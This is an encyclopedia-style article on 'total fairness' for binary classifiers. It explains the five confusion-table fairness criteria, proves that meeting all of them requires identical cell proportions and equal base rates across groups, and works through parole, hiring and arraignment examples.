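# Total fairness: meeting every group fairness criterion at once

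## The four cells of a confusion table and the criteria built from them

Total fairness is a standard for algorithms that sort people into two classes, such as parolees who will or will not be arrested again, applicants to hire or turn down, and borrowers who will or will not repay. An algorithm meets the standard when each of five statistics about its predictions has the same value in every group being compared, for example men and women. Equality on each statistic is a fairness criterion in its own right.

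The term "total fairness" comes from a survey by Richard Berk, Hoda Heidari, Shahin Jabbari, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) gave six definitions of fairness, with total fairness last. The preprint is dated 30 May 2017. A revised version appeared online in *Sociological Methods & Research* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) and in print in the February 2021 issue (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2021), so citations to the same paper can carry three different years. In the preprint, they denied that anyone could achieve total fairness in practice. In the journal version, they added an exception for "highly artificial simulations".

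Legislation gives little help in choosing among such criteria. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but does not specify how to measure it. Someone must therefore choose a statistic, and nearly all the candidates are calculated from the confusion table.

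### One table for each group

Suppose an algorithm makes a yes-or-no prediction about each person, and time then reveals the actual outcome. Every person lands in one of four cells, according to what the algorithm predicted and what happened. A confusion table counts the people in each cell, and each group gets its own. Berk and colleagues invented an example with 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole, in which a "positive" is a person who fails on parole. Here are their two tables printed as one:

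| | Predicted to fail | Predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed** | True positives: 300 women, 600 men | False negatives: 200 women, 400 men |
| **Succeeded** | False positives: 200 women, 200 men | True negatives: 300 women, 300 men |

Raw counts can't be compared directly between groups of different sizes, so the first step is to divide each count by the size of its group. This gives the cell proportions, written TP, FN, FP and TN. They are 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 for the women, and 0.40, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.20 for the men. Each group's four proportions add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth.

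Six further quantities follow from these four.

| Quantity | Formula | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | TP + FN | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Selection rate (q) | TP + FP | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 0.60 | 0.43 |

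The base rate is the share of the group that actually fails. The selection rate is the share that the algorithm predicts will fail. TPR and FPR are calculated along the rows of the confusion table. TPR is how often the algorithm predicted failure for people who failed, and FPR is how often it did so for people who didn't. PPV and NPV are calculated down the columns, and they measure how often each kind of prediction was right.

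Berk and colleagues made the men's table by doubling the top row of the women's table and leaving the rest unchanged. TPR and FPR stayed the same, but both predictive values changed, NPV by a lot.

### The five criteria

| Criterion | Must be equal across groups | Women | Men | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | TP + FP | 0.50 | 0.53 | Demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate |
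| Equalized odds | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.40 | Separation, error rate balance, conditional procedure accuracy equality, disparate mistreatment |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | TP / (TP + FP) and TN / (TN + FN) | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.75 and 0.43 | Sufficiency |
| Treatment equality | FN / FP | 1 | 2 | None in common use |
| Overall accuracy equality | TP + TN | 0.60 | 0.60 | Equal accuracy |

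The parole algorithm passes two of the five, equalized odds and overall accuracy equality, and fails the other three.

Statistical parity addresses the complaint that the algorithm selects people from one group more often than people from another. Its formula does not include actual outcomes, and most of the objections start there. Berk and colleagues warned that a court could satisfy it by jailing women who pose no danger, just to equalize the release rates of men and women. Grazioso and colleagues give a milder example from medicine, where clinicians have no reason to want equal rates of predicted illness for men and women if the illness is more common in one sex.

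Equalized odds addresses complaints about the algorithm's errors. A parolee who would have stayed out of trouble can complain if his group has a higher FPR, meaning that the algorithm wrongly flags such people more often in his group than in others. A difference in TPR supports a similar complaint about people who did go on to fail, because the algorithm catches a larger share of them in one group than in another.

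Conditional use accuracy equality addresses the complaint that the same prediction means different things for different groups. In the example, 40 percent of the women predicted to succeed fail, compared with 57 percent of the men. A parole board that knew this would have good reason to trust the prediction less for men. "Use" in the name refers to the moment when a board applies the prediction, before the outcome is known. In the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, critics pointed to unequal error rates, and the developer replied that the scores were equally predictive for both races.

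Treatment equality addresses the complaint that an algorithm's mistakes tend to be harsh for one group and lenient for another. Berk and colleagues interpret the ratio of false negatives to false positives as the relative weight given to each error. If an algorithm produces 20 false negatives and 60 false positives, one false negative carries the weight of three false positives. In the parole algorithm, a false positive therefore has twice the weight of a false negative for men, and the same weight for women. They chose the word "treatment" because an analyst can adjust this weight for each group to achieve some other kind of fairness. Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, call the criterion atypical because it is not a probability. It can also hold when the algorithm is much less accurate for one group than for another. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning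 Fairness Notions*, constructed a hiring example in which both sexes have one false negative for every two false positives, yet the algorithm is right about 62.5 percent of the men and only 25 percent of the women.

Overall accuracy equality is the easiest criterion to explain. It addresses the complaint that an algorithm is worse at judging one group. Its weakness is that it counts every mistake alike. In another hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, the predictions are correct for five of eight women and five of eight men, so the criterion is met. But all three mistakes about women reject qualified candidates, while all three about men accept unqualified ones.

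Because all five criteria are calculated from the same four cells, changing predictions to meet one tends to affect the others. Berk and colleagues adjusted the men's predictions so that 200 of the men who fail moved from the false negatives to the true positives. The men's ratio of false negatives to false positives fell to 1 and their NPV rose to 0.60, both matching the women's. But the men's TPR rose to 0.80 and their accuracy to 0.73, so the two groups no longer matched on these measures as they had before. The gap in selection rates also widened from 3 to 17 percentage points.

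### Names that mislead

The names in the table are standard, but authors use them inconsistently, so anyone reading a fairness audit should check the formula before relying on the name. Makhlouf and colleagues use "predictive equality" for equal FPR, while Defrance and De Bie use it for equal reliability of negative predictions. "Predictive parity" means equal PPV alone in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), but *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists it as another name for sufficiency, which also requires equal NPV. The most confusing name is "separation", which most recent authors use for equalized odds but Berk and colleagues use for data in which perfect prediction is possible.

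Attribution varies too. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) credits sufficiency to Berk's paper, which never uses the word in that sense.

### What counts as a positive

A positive can be good or bad news for the person being assessed. In the parole example, it is a predicted failure, which Berk and colleagues call positive only because the assessment is designed to detect failure. In hiring or college admission, the positive is the outcome people want.

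Whether the positive prediction is desirable changes which mistakes hurt the person. In parole decisions, a false positive is somebody who would have succeeded on parole but may stay locked up. In hiring, a false positive is an unqualified applicant who got the job, and the person hurt is a false negative, a qualified applicant who was rejected. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore recommend equal TPR, one half of equalized odds, where the positive is desirable, as in hiring, and equal FPR, the other half, where it is undesirable, as in firing or criminal risk assessment.

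Total fairness does not depend on which outcome is labeled positive. Swapping the positive and negative labels exchanges TP with TN and FN with FP. The selection rate q becomes 1 − q, PPV and NPV swap values, TPR becomes 1 − FPR, FPR becomes 1 − TPR, the error ratio is inverted, and accuracy is unchanged. If the two groups have equal values for all of these measures before the swap, they also have equal values after it.

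### Empty cells

Some of the ratios are undefined when cells are empty. Berk and colleagues consider an algorithm that predicts failure for everybody, 500 men and 50 women, with a base rate of 0.80 in both groups. It makes no negative predictions, so NPV is zero divided by zero, and their table shows a dash for it. Treatment equality has a similar problem. Their definition allows either FN / FP or FP / FN, but with no false negatives and 100 false positives among the men, the first is 0 and the second is undefined.

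A perfect algorithm has no false negatives and no false positives, so its error ratio is undefined whichever count is the denominator. Read literally, the definition means that a perfect algorithm would not count as totally fair, which can't be what anyone intended. One could rewrite treatment equality as a product, requiring the women's FN times the men's FP to equal the men's FN times the women's FP. That avoids the division, but a group with no errors then passes against any other group.

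Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, compare groups by subtracting their rates, partly because differences run into division by zero less often than ratios do. A difference is still undefined when either group's rate is undefined. They generated all 553,270,671 ways of filling two confusion tables with 56 people, and their histograms needed a separate bar for undefined values.

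The four cell proportions have no such trouble. They exist for any group with at least one person in it.

### Five parts or four

Berk and colleagues define total fairness as meeting all five criteria in the table above at once. Makhlouf and colleagues list only four: statistical parity, equalized odds, conditional use accuracy equality and treatment equality. They take overall accuracy equality to follow from these four, but that needs its own proof.

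Their example of an algorithm that achieves total fairness is tiny. Five women and ten men apply for a job:

| | Women | Men | Share of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| False negatives | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| False positives | 2 | 4 | 0.40 |
| True negatives | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |

Both groups have a selection rate of 0.60, a TPR of 0.50, an FPR of 0.67, a PPV of 0.33, an NPV of 0.50, an accuracy of 0.40 and half as many false negatives as false positives, so all five criteria hold. Yet the algorithm is wrong more often than right, and it is more likely to accept an unqualified applicant than a qualified one. A very poor algorithm can satisfy total fairness because the criteria only constrain how the groups compare.

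Each count in the men's column is twice the women's, so the shares are identical. Whenever the shares are identical, every formula in this family gives the same value for both groups if it is defined, and all five criteria hold. It is much less obvious that the five criteria can hold together only when the shares are identical.

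## Why meeting every criterion forces identical proportions

The five criteria give seven equations. Statistical parity, treatment equality and overall accuracy equality each require one number to match across groups, while equalized odds and conditional use accuracy equality each require two. But a group's table has three free numbers, because its four cell proportions add up to 1. Three equations should therefore be enough to make two groups' tables match, if they are the right three, and the other four should then hold automatically.

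Identical cell proportions satisfy all five criteria, as the hiring example illustrated. It remains to prove that nothing else does.

### Rebuilding the table from three numbers

Suppose an auditor knows only a group's selection rate q, its PPV and its NPV. The selection rate divides the group by prediction, and the two predictive values divide each part into right and wrong predictions. That is enough to recover all four cells:

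| Cell | Formula | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| TP | q × PPV | 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 |
| FP | q × (1 − PPV) | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 |
| FN | (1 − q) × (1 − NPV) | 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 |
| TN | (1 − q) × NPV | 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 |

The last column uses the hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, and the formulas return the shares that a direct count gives.

If two groups meet statistical parity and conditional use accuracy equality, they have the same q, PPV and NPV. The four formulas use only these three numbers, so both groups have the same cells. The two criteria together therefore imply equalized odds, treatment equality and overall accuracy equality.

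The argument still holds when some cells are empty. If an algorithm gives everybody in one group a positive prediction, NPV is undefined for that group, but 1 − q is zero, so FN and TN are both zero. Statistical parity ensures the same is true in the other group.

Adding the formulas for TP and FN gives the base rate:

p = q × PPV + (1 − q) × (1 − NPV)

So the two criteria also force the groups to have equal base rates. In practice, this is the most important part of the proof, because a designer can change an algorithm's predictions but not the number of parolees in each group who are later arrested. Defrance and De Bie (2023) reached the same equations by combining the constraints on two normalized tables. They label the combination "impossible", meaning that it works only if the data happen to have equal base rates.

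The same argument works for algorithms that produce a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) replaces each score with the share of people at that score whose outcome is positive. If that share is the same in both groups at every score, averaging the shares over the people in either group gives that group's base rate. If the scores also have the same distribution in both groups, the two averages are equal, and so are the base rates. When base rates differ, therefore, no score, even a perfect one, can meet both conditions.

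### What identical tables guarantee

The easy direction of the proof covers more than the five criteria. *FACT* (2020) stacks the two groups' confusion matrices into one array of eight entries and writes common fairness definitions as linear or quadratic functions of those entries. Total fairness therefore also guarantees equal false negative rates, equal shares of positive predictions that are wrong, and any other criterion based only on the cell proportions.

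Total fairness guarantees nothing about data outside the table. Suppose an algorithm predicts failure for every parolee who scores above 0.5. Two groups could have identical tables even if everyone flagged in one group scores 0.51 and everyone flagged in the other scores 0.99.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, then however many criteria they satisfy, some further criterion will reveal the difference. The exception is when all the criteria of interest are combinations of a fixed number of quantities, in which case checking that many criteria can be enough. The confusion table fits this exception, with three quantities. A short list of criteria can therefore show that two tables are identical, but it can't show that an algorithm treats two groups alike in every respect.

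### The same result as statistical independence

Two quantities are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Total fairness means that group membership is independent of the pair (actual outcome, prediction).

The parole example, with 1,000 women and 1,500 men, violates total fairness. Men make up 60 percent of the parolees, so under total fairness they would make up 60 percent of every cell. Instead, they make up 400 of the 600 people (67 percent) who failed after the algorithm predicted success, and 300 of the 600 (50 percent) who succeeded as predicted. A person's cell therefore gives some information about their sex.

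Each of the two criteria in the proof is an independence statement too. Statistical parity means that group is independent of prediction. Conditional use accuracy equality means that, among people with the same prediction, group is independent of outcome. By a standard rule called contraction, these two statements together imply that group is jointly independent of prediction and outcome. Lean Machine Learning, an online collection of lemmas, proves the rule in two lines. Applied here, the proof starts with the probability that a person belongs to a certain group, given both the prediction and the outcome. By conditional use accuracy equality, this probability doesn't depend on the outcome once the prediction is known. By statistical parity, it doesn't depend on the prediction either, so it equals the group's share of the population.

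The argument above holds for any number of groups and outcomes. In *Equal Confusion Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2023) define their fairness standard as this joint independence, for any number of classes and groups. One of their illustrations has three groups and three possible labels, giving each group nine cells. They also recommend treating combinations such as Hispanic women as separate groups, and the argument above covers them unchanged.

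With more than two classes, though, the proportions are forced to be identical only if the criteria are applied in full. A table with three labels has eight free numbers. Statistical parity supplies two equations, because two selection rates determine the third. The full version of conditional use accuracy equality supplies two for each predicted label, for a total of eight. Grazioso and colleagues propose a weaker multi-class measure, which only requires each predicted label to be right equally often in every group. With two labels, this is the same as conditional use accuracy equality. With three, it supplies three equations instead of six, so the groups' tables can differ. For example, everyone wrongly predicted to be low risk might turn out to be medium risk in one group and high risk in another, and the measure would not detect the difference.

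### A second route, through equalized odds

Like conditional use accuracy equality, equalized odds forces identical proportions across groups when combined with statistical parity, but with one exception.

An algorithm selects actual positives at the rate TPR and actual negatives at the rate FPR. A group's selection rate is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of person is:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

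Under equalized odds, groups a and b share the same TPR and FPR. Under statistical parity, they also have the same q. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

0 = (p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR)

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the algorithm is equally likely to flag people who will succeed and people who will fail, so its predictions carry no information about the outcome. This reference calls such an algorithm an uninformative classifier. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) states the same result for the usual case, where base rates differ.

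If the base rates are equal, equalized odds finishes the job without any help from statistical parity:

- TP = p × TPR
- FN = p × (1 − TPR)
- FP = (1 − p) × FPR
- TN = (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

Two groups with the same p, TPR and FPR also have the same proportion in each cell of the confusion matrix. So if two groups have the same base rate, equalized odds is enough to guarantee total fairness. This is the contraction rule again, with outcome and prediction swapped, so it also holds for any number of classes.

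Matsui Smola and Smola derive a more general identity, which also applies when the error rates differ. For yes-or-no predictions it becomes

q_a − q_b = p_a × (TPR_a − TPR_b) + (1 − p_a) × (FPR_a − FPR_b) + (p_a − p_b) × (TPR_b − FPR_b)

This splits a gap in selection rates into parts due to unequal TPRs, unequal FPRs and unequal base rates. Let a be the men and b the women in the parole example. Their TPRs and FPRs match, so the first two terms are zero. The base rates are 0.67 and 0.50, and TPR minus FPR is 0.20, so the last term is about 0.03, which is the whole gap between the selection rates of 0.53 and 0.50. When Berk and colleagues adjusted the men's predictions to achieve treatment equality, the men's TPR rose by 0.20. This added 0.67 × 0.20, or about 0.13, to the gap, which grew to 17 percentage points.

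The last term also shows why better predictions can make statistical parity harder to reach. When groups have equal error rates, the gap in their selection rates is the gap in their base rates multiplied by TPR minus FPR. If the base rates differ by 20 percentage points, the gap in selection rates is zero for an uninformative classifier, 10 points for one whose TPR exceeds its FPR by 0.5, and 20 points for a perfect one.

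Defrance and De Bie list statistical parity with equalized odds among the combinations that are "possible" at unequal base rates. But their own solution has TPR equal to FPR, so its predictions carry no information about the outcome. It passes their test because every cell can still take a range of values, and the test does not check whether predictions are informative. This entry is therefore not a useful option for readers choosing criteria from the list.

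Unlike the proof from three numbers, this argument breaks down with more than two outcomes. Grazioso and colleagues point out that statistical parity and equalized odds can then coexist under strict conditions. For instance, suppose that people turn out to be low, medium or high risk in these proportions:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Group b | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
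| Chance of a "low" prediction, either group | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Everyone who doesn't get a "low" prediction gets a "high" one. Equalized odds holds, because the bottom row applies to both groups. Statistical parity also holds, because half of each group gets a "low" prediction. The predictions are informative and the base rates differ. But this is not total fairness, because of the people predicted to be low risk, 48 percent are actually low risk in group a and 64 percent in group b.

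### Which criteria are redundant

Several other sets of conditions force identical tables, some with exceptions. The table below assumes that there are two outcomes and that each group contains both actual positives and actual negatives.

| What matches across groups | Does it force identical proportions? |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity and conditional use accuracy equality | Yes |
| Equalized odds and base rates | Yes |
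| Statistical parity, treatment equality and overall accuracy equality | Yes |
| Statistical parity and equalized odds | Yes, unless the classifier is uninformative |
| Conditional use accuracy equality and base rates | Yes, unless the classifier is uninformative |
| Equalized odds and conditional use accuracy equality | Yes, unless every prediction is right or every prediction is wrong |

The third row is a little surprising, because it uses neither of the criteria that get the most attention. The three criteria that each compare a single number are enough to force identical proportions. Equal accuracy means FN + FP is the same in both groups. Treatment equality means the errors split between false negatives and false positives in the same way, so FN and FP each match. Statistical parity means TP + FP matches, so TP must match too, and so must TN, which is the remainder.

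The exception in the fifth row comes from the formula for the base rate. If p, PPV and NPV match, then either q matches or PPV equals 1 − NPV, which means that people fail equally often whatever the algorithm predicted. Suppose 80 percent of both men and women fail, and the algorithm flags 30 percent of men and 60 percent of women at random. PPV is then 0.8 and NPV is 0.2 for both sexes, even though the algorithm flags women twice as often.

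The last row needs care. Gursoy and Kakadiaris write that any three of TPR, PPV, NPV and the true negative rate (TNR, equal to 1 − FPR) determine the fourth and the whole table. TPR gives the ratio of TP to FN, PPV gives the ratio of TP to FP, and NPV gives the ratio of TN to FN, so together they link all four cells. But if an algorithm makes no errors, all four rates equal 1 and nothing links TP to TN, so the group could be 80 percent or 20 percent positive. The proportion is also undetermined if every prediction is wrong.

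Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem covers both exceptions. They show that when base rates differ, a score can satisfy both equalized odds and its counterpart for predictive values only if the score determines the outcome exactly. An algorithm that is always wrong also meets this condition, because reversing its answers gives the correct outcomes.

Treatment equality is the easiest of the five criteria to get as a by-product. Equal PPV (half of conditional use accuracy equality) means that groups have the same ratio of TP to FP, and equal TPR (half of equalized odds) means that they have the same ratio of TP to FN. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives FN / FP, so the two conditions together imply treatment equality, as long as there are true positives and some errors of each kind. Defrance and De Bie found that any two of equal PPV, equal TPR and treatment equality imply the third, and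 that the same is true of equal FPR, equal NPV and treatment equality.

### Equal accuracy does not come free with equalized odds

Makhlouf and colleagues left overall accuracy equality out of their list because they incorrectly claimed, in Proposition 5.3, that equalized odds and conditional use accuracy equality each imply it.

Accuracy is an average of TPR and TNR, weighted by the base rate:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

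If two groups both have a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.6, equalized odds holds, but their accuracy differs if their base rates do. A group with a base rate of 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75, while a group with a base rate of 0.2 has an accuracy of 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.66. The second group's accuracy is lower because the algorithm classifies positives more accurately than negatives, and that group has a smaller share of positives.

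The other half of the proposition, about conditional use accuracy equality, fails in the same way, because accuracy also equals q × PPV + (1 − q) × NPV, where q is the selection rate. If both groups have a PPV of 0.9 and an NPV of 0.6, selection rates of 0.5 and 0.2 again give accuracies of 0.75 and 0.66.

Berk and colleagues had already published a counterexample, though they used it to show that equalized odds can hold when base rates differ. Their tables cover 900 women and 2,200 men, with a TPR of 0.60 and a TNR of 0.50 for both sexes. The algorithm is right about 500 of the women (55.6 percent) and 1,200 of the men (54.5 percent), a difference small enough to miss. In the parole example, accuracy is equal even though the base rates are 17 points apart, because TPR and TNR both happen to be 0.60, which makes accuracy 0.60 at any base rate.

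Groups with equal error rates can still differ in accuracy, because accuracy also depends on each group's base rate, which equalized odds ignores. Equalized odds is easily mistaken for the stricter criterion because it compares each type of error separately, while accuracy combines them. Grazioso and colleagues call it "strictly stronger" than equal accuracy for this reason. An auditor who finds equal error rates and skips the accuracy check could miss a nine-point difference, as in the first example above.

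Makhlouf and colleagues' definition of total fairness still holds after the correction, because their list includes statistical parity and conditional use accuracy equality. Together, these two criteria force the groups to have identical tables and therefore equal accuracy.

### Same answer for all, a coin toss, and perfect prediction

Berk and colleagues work through two "trivial cases" and add a third, all with a base rate of 0.80 for both sexes. In one trivial case, the algorithm predicts failure for all 500 men and 50 women. In the other, it predicts failure at random, with a probability of 0.30 for each person. In the third case, it is always right.

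| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | What fails once base rates differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure for everyone | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | Conditional use accuracy equality, overall accuracy equality |
| Random, probability 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.38 | Both of those, and treatment equality |
| Perfect prediction | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Statistical parity |

With equal base rates, men and women have the same proportions in all three cases. In the random case, as Berk and colleagues note in a footnote, the counts match only if the tosses come out exactly as expected. Fifty real tosses would often produce more or fewer than 15 predicted failures among the women, and the tables would then differ by chance.

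Berk and colleagues then vary the base rates. When everyone is predicted to fail and 500 men fail instead of 400, the men's base rate and PPV both rise to 0.83, while the women's stay at 0.80. In the random case, they multiply the number of women who succeed by ten. The women's base rate and PPV both fall to 0.29, compared with 0.80 for the men. Statistical parity and equalized odds hold throughout, as expected from the second route for uninformative classifiers. An algorithm can therefore meet both criteria without using any information about the people it judges, and an auditor who sees both hold at clearly unequal base rates should suspect that the algorithm is uninformative.

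Even perfect prediction violates statistical parity when base rates differ. Berk and colleagues double the number of women who succeed from 10 to 20, which lowers the women's base rate of failure to 0.67. Equalized odds and conditional use accuracy equality still hold because the algorithm still makes no mistakes. But it flags exactly the people who will fail, which is 80 percent of the men and 67 percent of the women, so statistical parity does not hold. Berk and colleagues present this as a case where perfect prediction preserves fairness, and mention the loss of statistical parity only in a footnote.

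So when base rates differ, even an algorithm that never errs is not totally fair. Rewriting treatment equality to avoid its undefined ratio would not make the algorithm totally fair, because its selection rates would still differ between groups. Satisfying statistical parity would require deliberate errors, and by the proof above, even an algorithm with those errors could not be totally fair while the base rates differ.

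### Identical tables can be identically bad

When base rates are equal, total fairness has the opposite problem. It permits almost any algorithm, including the hiring algorithm that favors unqualified applicants. Reversing all of that algorithm's predictions would raise its accuracy from 0.40 to 0.60, and it would still be totally fair, since reversal swaps TP with FN and FP with TN in both groups. Rejecting all fifteen applicants would also be 60 percent accurate. Both that policy and hiring exactly the six qualified applicants would give the two sexes tables with the same proportions. Total fairness therefore provides no basis for choosing among these algorithms.

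Total fairness also doesn't determine who ends up in which cell of each group's table. Makhlouf and colleagues give another example with five women and five men, whose tables have the same proportions as before. The algorithm rejects a qualified woman who has eight years of experience and the highest education level of the ten, but accepts a man with the same experience and slightly less education. Her rejection is the women's one false negative and a different man's rejection is the men's, so the tables match.

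## Checking whether the groups' base rates allow it

Total fairness requires equal base rates, so an auditor can start by comparing the two groups' base rates, using outcome records alone, before anyone builds a model. If the rates differ and the records are sound, no amount of tuning will achieve total fairness.

The gap in base rates also limits how similar the two confusion tables can be. Because the base rate is TP + FN, a 10-point gap means the groups' differences in TP and FN add up to at least 10 points, so at least one of those cells differs by 5 points or more. The same goes for FP and TN. Equal base rates aren't enough, because the algorithm must also have equal error rates for both groups, which can be hard if their risks are spread differently.

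### One row doubled

The parole example isolates the effect of base rates, because the men's table is the same as the women's except that it has twice as many failures. The last column shows the men's results after Berk and colleagues retuned the algorithm for men.

| | Women | Men | Men, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP, FN, FP, TN (people) | 300, 200, 200, 300 | 600, 400, 200, 300 | 800, 200, 200, 300 |
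| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| TPR | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| PPV | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| NPV | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| FN / FP | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Doubling the row of failures does not change TPR or FPR, because each depends only on cells within one row. Conditional use accuracy equality and treatment equality no longer hold, because they depend on the ratio of a cell in the doubled row to a cell in the other row. The ratios of true to false positives, true to false negatives, and false negatives to false positives each change by a factor of two, as does the ratio of failures to successes.

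Retuning made the error ratio and NPV equal across the groups, but TPR and accuracy were no longer equal and the gap in PPV widened. It also made the number of men predicted to fail equal to the number who did fail, 1,000, which Berk and colleagues count as a gain in credibility. Of the seven numbers that total fairness compares, three matched before retuning and three matched afterwards, but only FPR matched both times. The base rates stayed at 0.50 and 0.67, so no retuning could have matched all seven.

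The example also makes retuning look better than it would with real data, because it turns 200 false negatives into true positives without adding any false positives. Lowering a real algorithm's threshold for men would normally also flag some men who go on to succeed.

### A five-point gap at arraignment

Berk and colleagues also analyzed real data from a jurisdiction concerned about racial bias in release decisions. At a preliminary arraignment there, a magistrate decides whom to release until the next court date and must by law consider public safety. The data covered 13,396 Black and 6,604 white offenders. The outcome was an arrest for a violent crime within 21 months, and the base rates were about 11 percent for Black offenders and about 6 percent for white offenders.

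The researchers fitted a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to each race. They first optimized accuracy for white offenders. Then they tuned the other forest until its predictions of no violent arrest were right about as often, 93 percent of the time compared with 94 percent. They called this conditional use accuracy equality, but they tuned and reported only half of that criterion, negative predictive value (NPV).

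They did not publish the full confusion tables, but the base rates and error rates are enough to rebuild them. The share of false positives among Black offenders, for example, is 0.89 × 0.24, or about 0.21. The published rates have only two decimal places, so the figures below are approximate.

| | Black offenders | White offenders |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| False negatives | 5.4% | 5.6% |
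| False positives | 21.4% | 1.9% |
| True negatives | 67.6% | 92.1% |
| Selection rate (predicted violent) | 27% | 2% |
| TPR | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| FPR | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| PPV | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| NPV | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| FN / FP | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.93 |

Berk and colleagues did publish the error ratios, which can be used to check the rebuilt tables. They reported about 4.2 false positives per false negative for Black offenders, and 3.1 false negatives per false positive for white offenders. The rebuilt tables give 4.0 and 3.0.

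The white PPV is the least certain number because it depends on very small cells. With rounding alone taken into account, it could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.26. Adding the published error ratios narrows it to between 0.18 and 0.21 and puts the Black PPV at 0.19 or 0.20, so about four in five predictions of violence were wrong in both groups. The unreported half of the criterion therefore probably came close to matching as well.

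Even so, the algorithm predicted violence for about 27 percent of Black offenders and 2 percent of white offenders, a 25-point gap, although the base rates differed by 5 points. Berk and colleagues attribute the large differences in error rates to the separate forests, which relied on different predictors. For instance, the age at which someone was first charged as an adult mattered a lot for Black offenders but not for white offenders.

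There is also an arithmetical reason. If two groups have the same PPV and the same NPV, the base-rate formula from the proof gives

q_a − q_b = (p_a − p_b) / (PPV + NPV − 1)

With a PPV of 0.20 and an NPV of 0.94, the divisor is 0.14, so each one-point difference in base rates requires a difference of about seven points in selection rates. Matching the predictive values exactly would have required a gap of about 36 points in selection rates. The actual gap was smaller because the predictive values did not match exactly. Under equalized odds, the selection rates could not have differed by more than 5 points.

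So the base rates made total fairness impossible in this jurisdiction, but they did not make a gap as large as 27 percent versus 2 percent unavoidable. Much of that gap came from the decision to equalize predictive values when the predictions were weak.

### How large the gaps are elsewhere

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) has the widest collection of base rates by group. It covers 32 combinations of an outcome and a group attribute, using data from Ukraine, Portugal, Taiwan, Bangladesh and the United States. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) gives rates for two datasets that fairness researchers often use: Adult, which records incomes from a US census, and COMPAS, which the news organization ProPublica compiled from Florida court and jail records. The table shows a selection of these rates alongside those from the arraignment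 study.

| Outcome | Base rates | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exam result, Ukraine | Women 30.9%, men 31.3% | 0.3 | Bell and colleagues |
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women 20.9%, men 24.2% | 3.3 | Bell and colleagues |
| Employment, US | Women 44.3%, men 48.7% | 4.4 | Bell and colleagues |
| Violent rearrest after arraignment | White 6%, Black 11% | 5 | Berk and colleagues |
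| High income, Adult | Non-white 15.3%, white 25.4% | 10.1 | *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* |
| Mathematics exam result, Ukraine | Urban 28.1%, rural 39.9% | 11.8 | Bell and colleagues |
| Recidivism within two years, COMPAS | White 39.1%, Black 52.3% | 13.2 | *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* |
| Public medical coverage, US | White 35.2%, Black 52.4% | 17.2 | Bell and colleagues |
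| High income, Adult | Women 10.9%, men 30.4% | 19.5 | *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* |
| Diabetes, patients in Bangladesh | Men 44.8%, women 90.1% | 45.3 | Bell and colleagues |

School exams are the clearest case of nearly equal rates. Bell and colleagues found a gap of about 0.3 points between the sexes on the Ukrainian mathematics exam, both in a sample of 1,222 students and in one of 51,283. But rural and urban students were almost 12 points apart on the same exam. An algorithm for predicting these results might come close to total fairness by sex but could not by place of residence, so base rates have to be checked for every attribute that matters.

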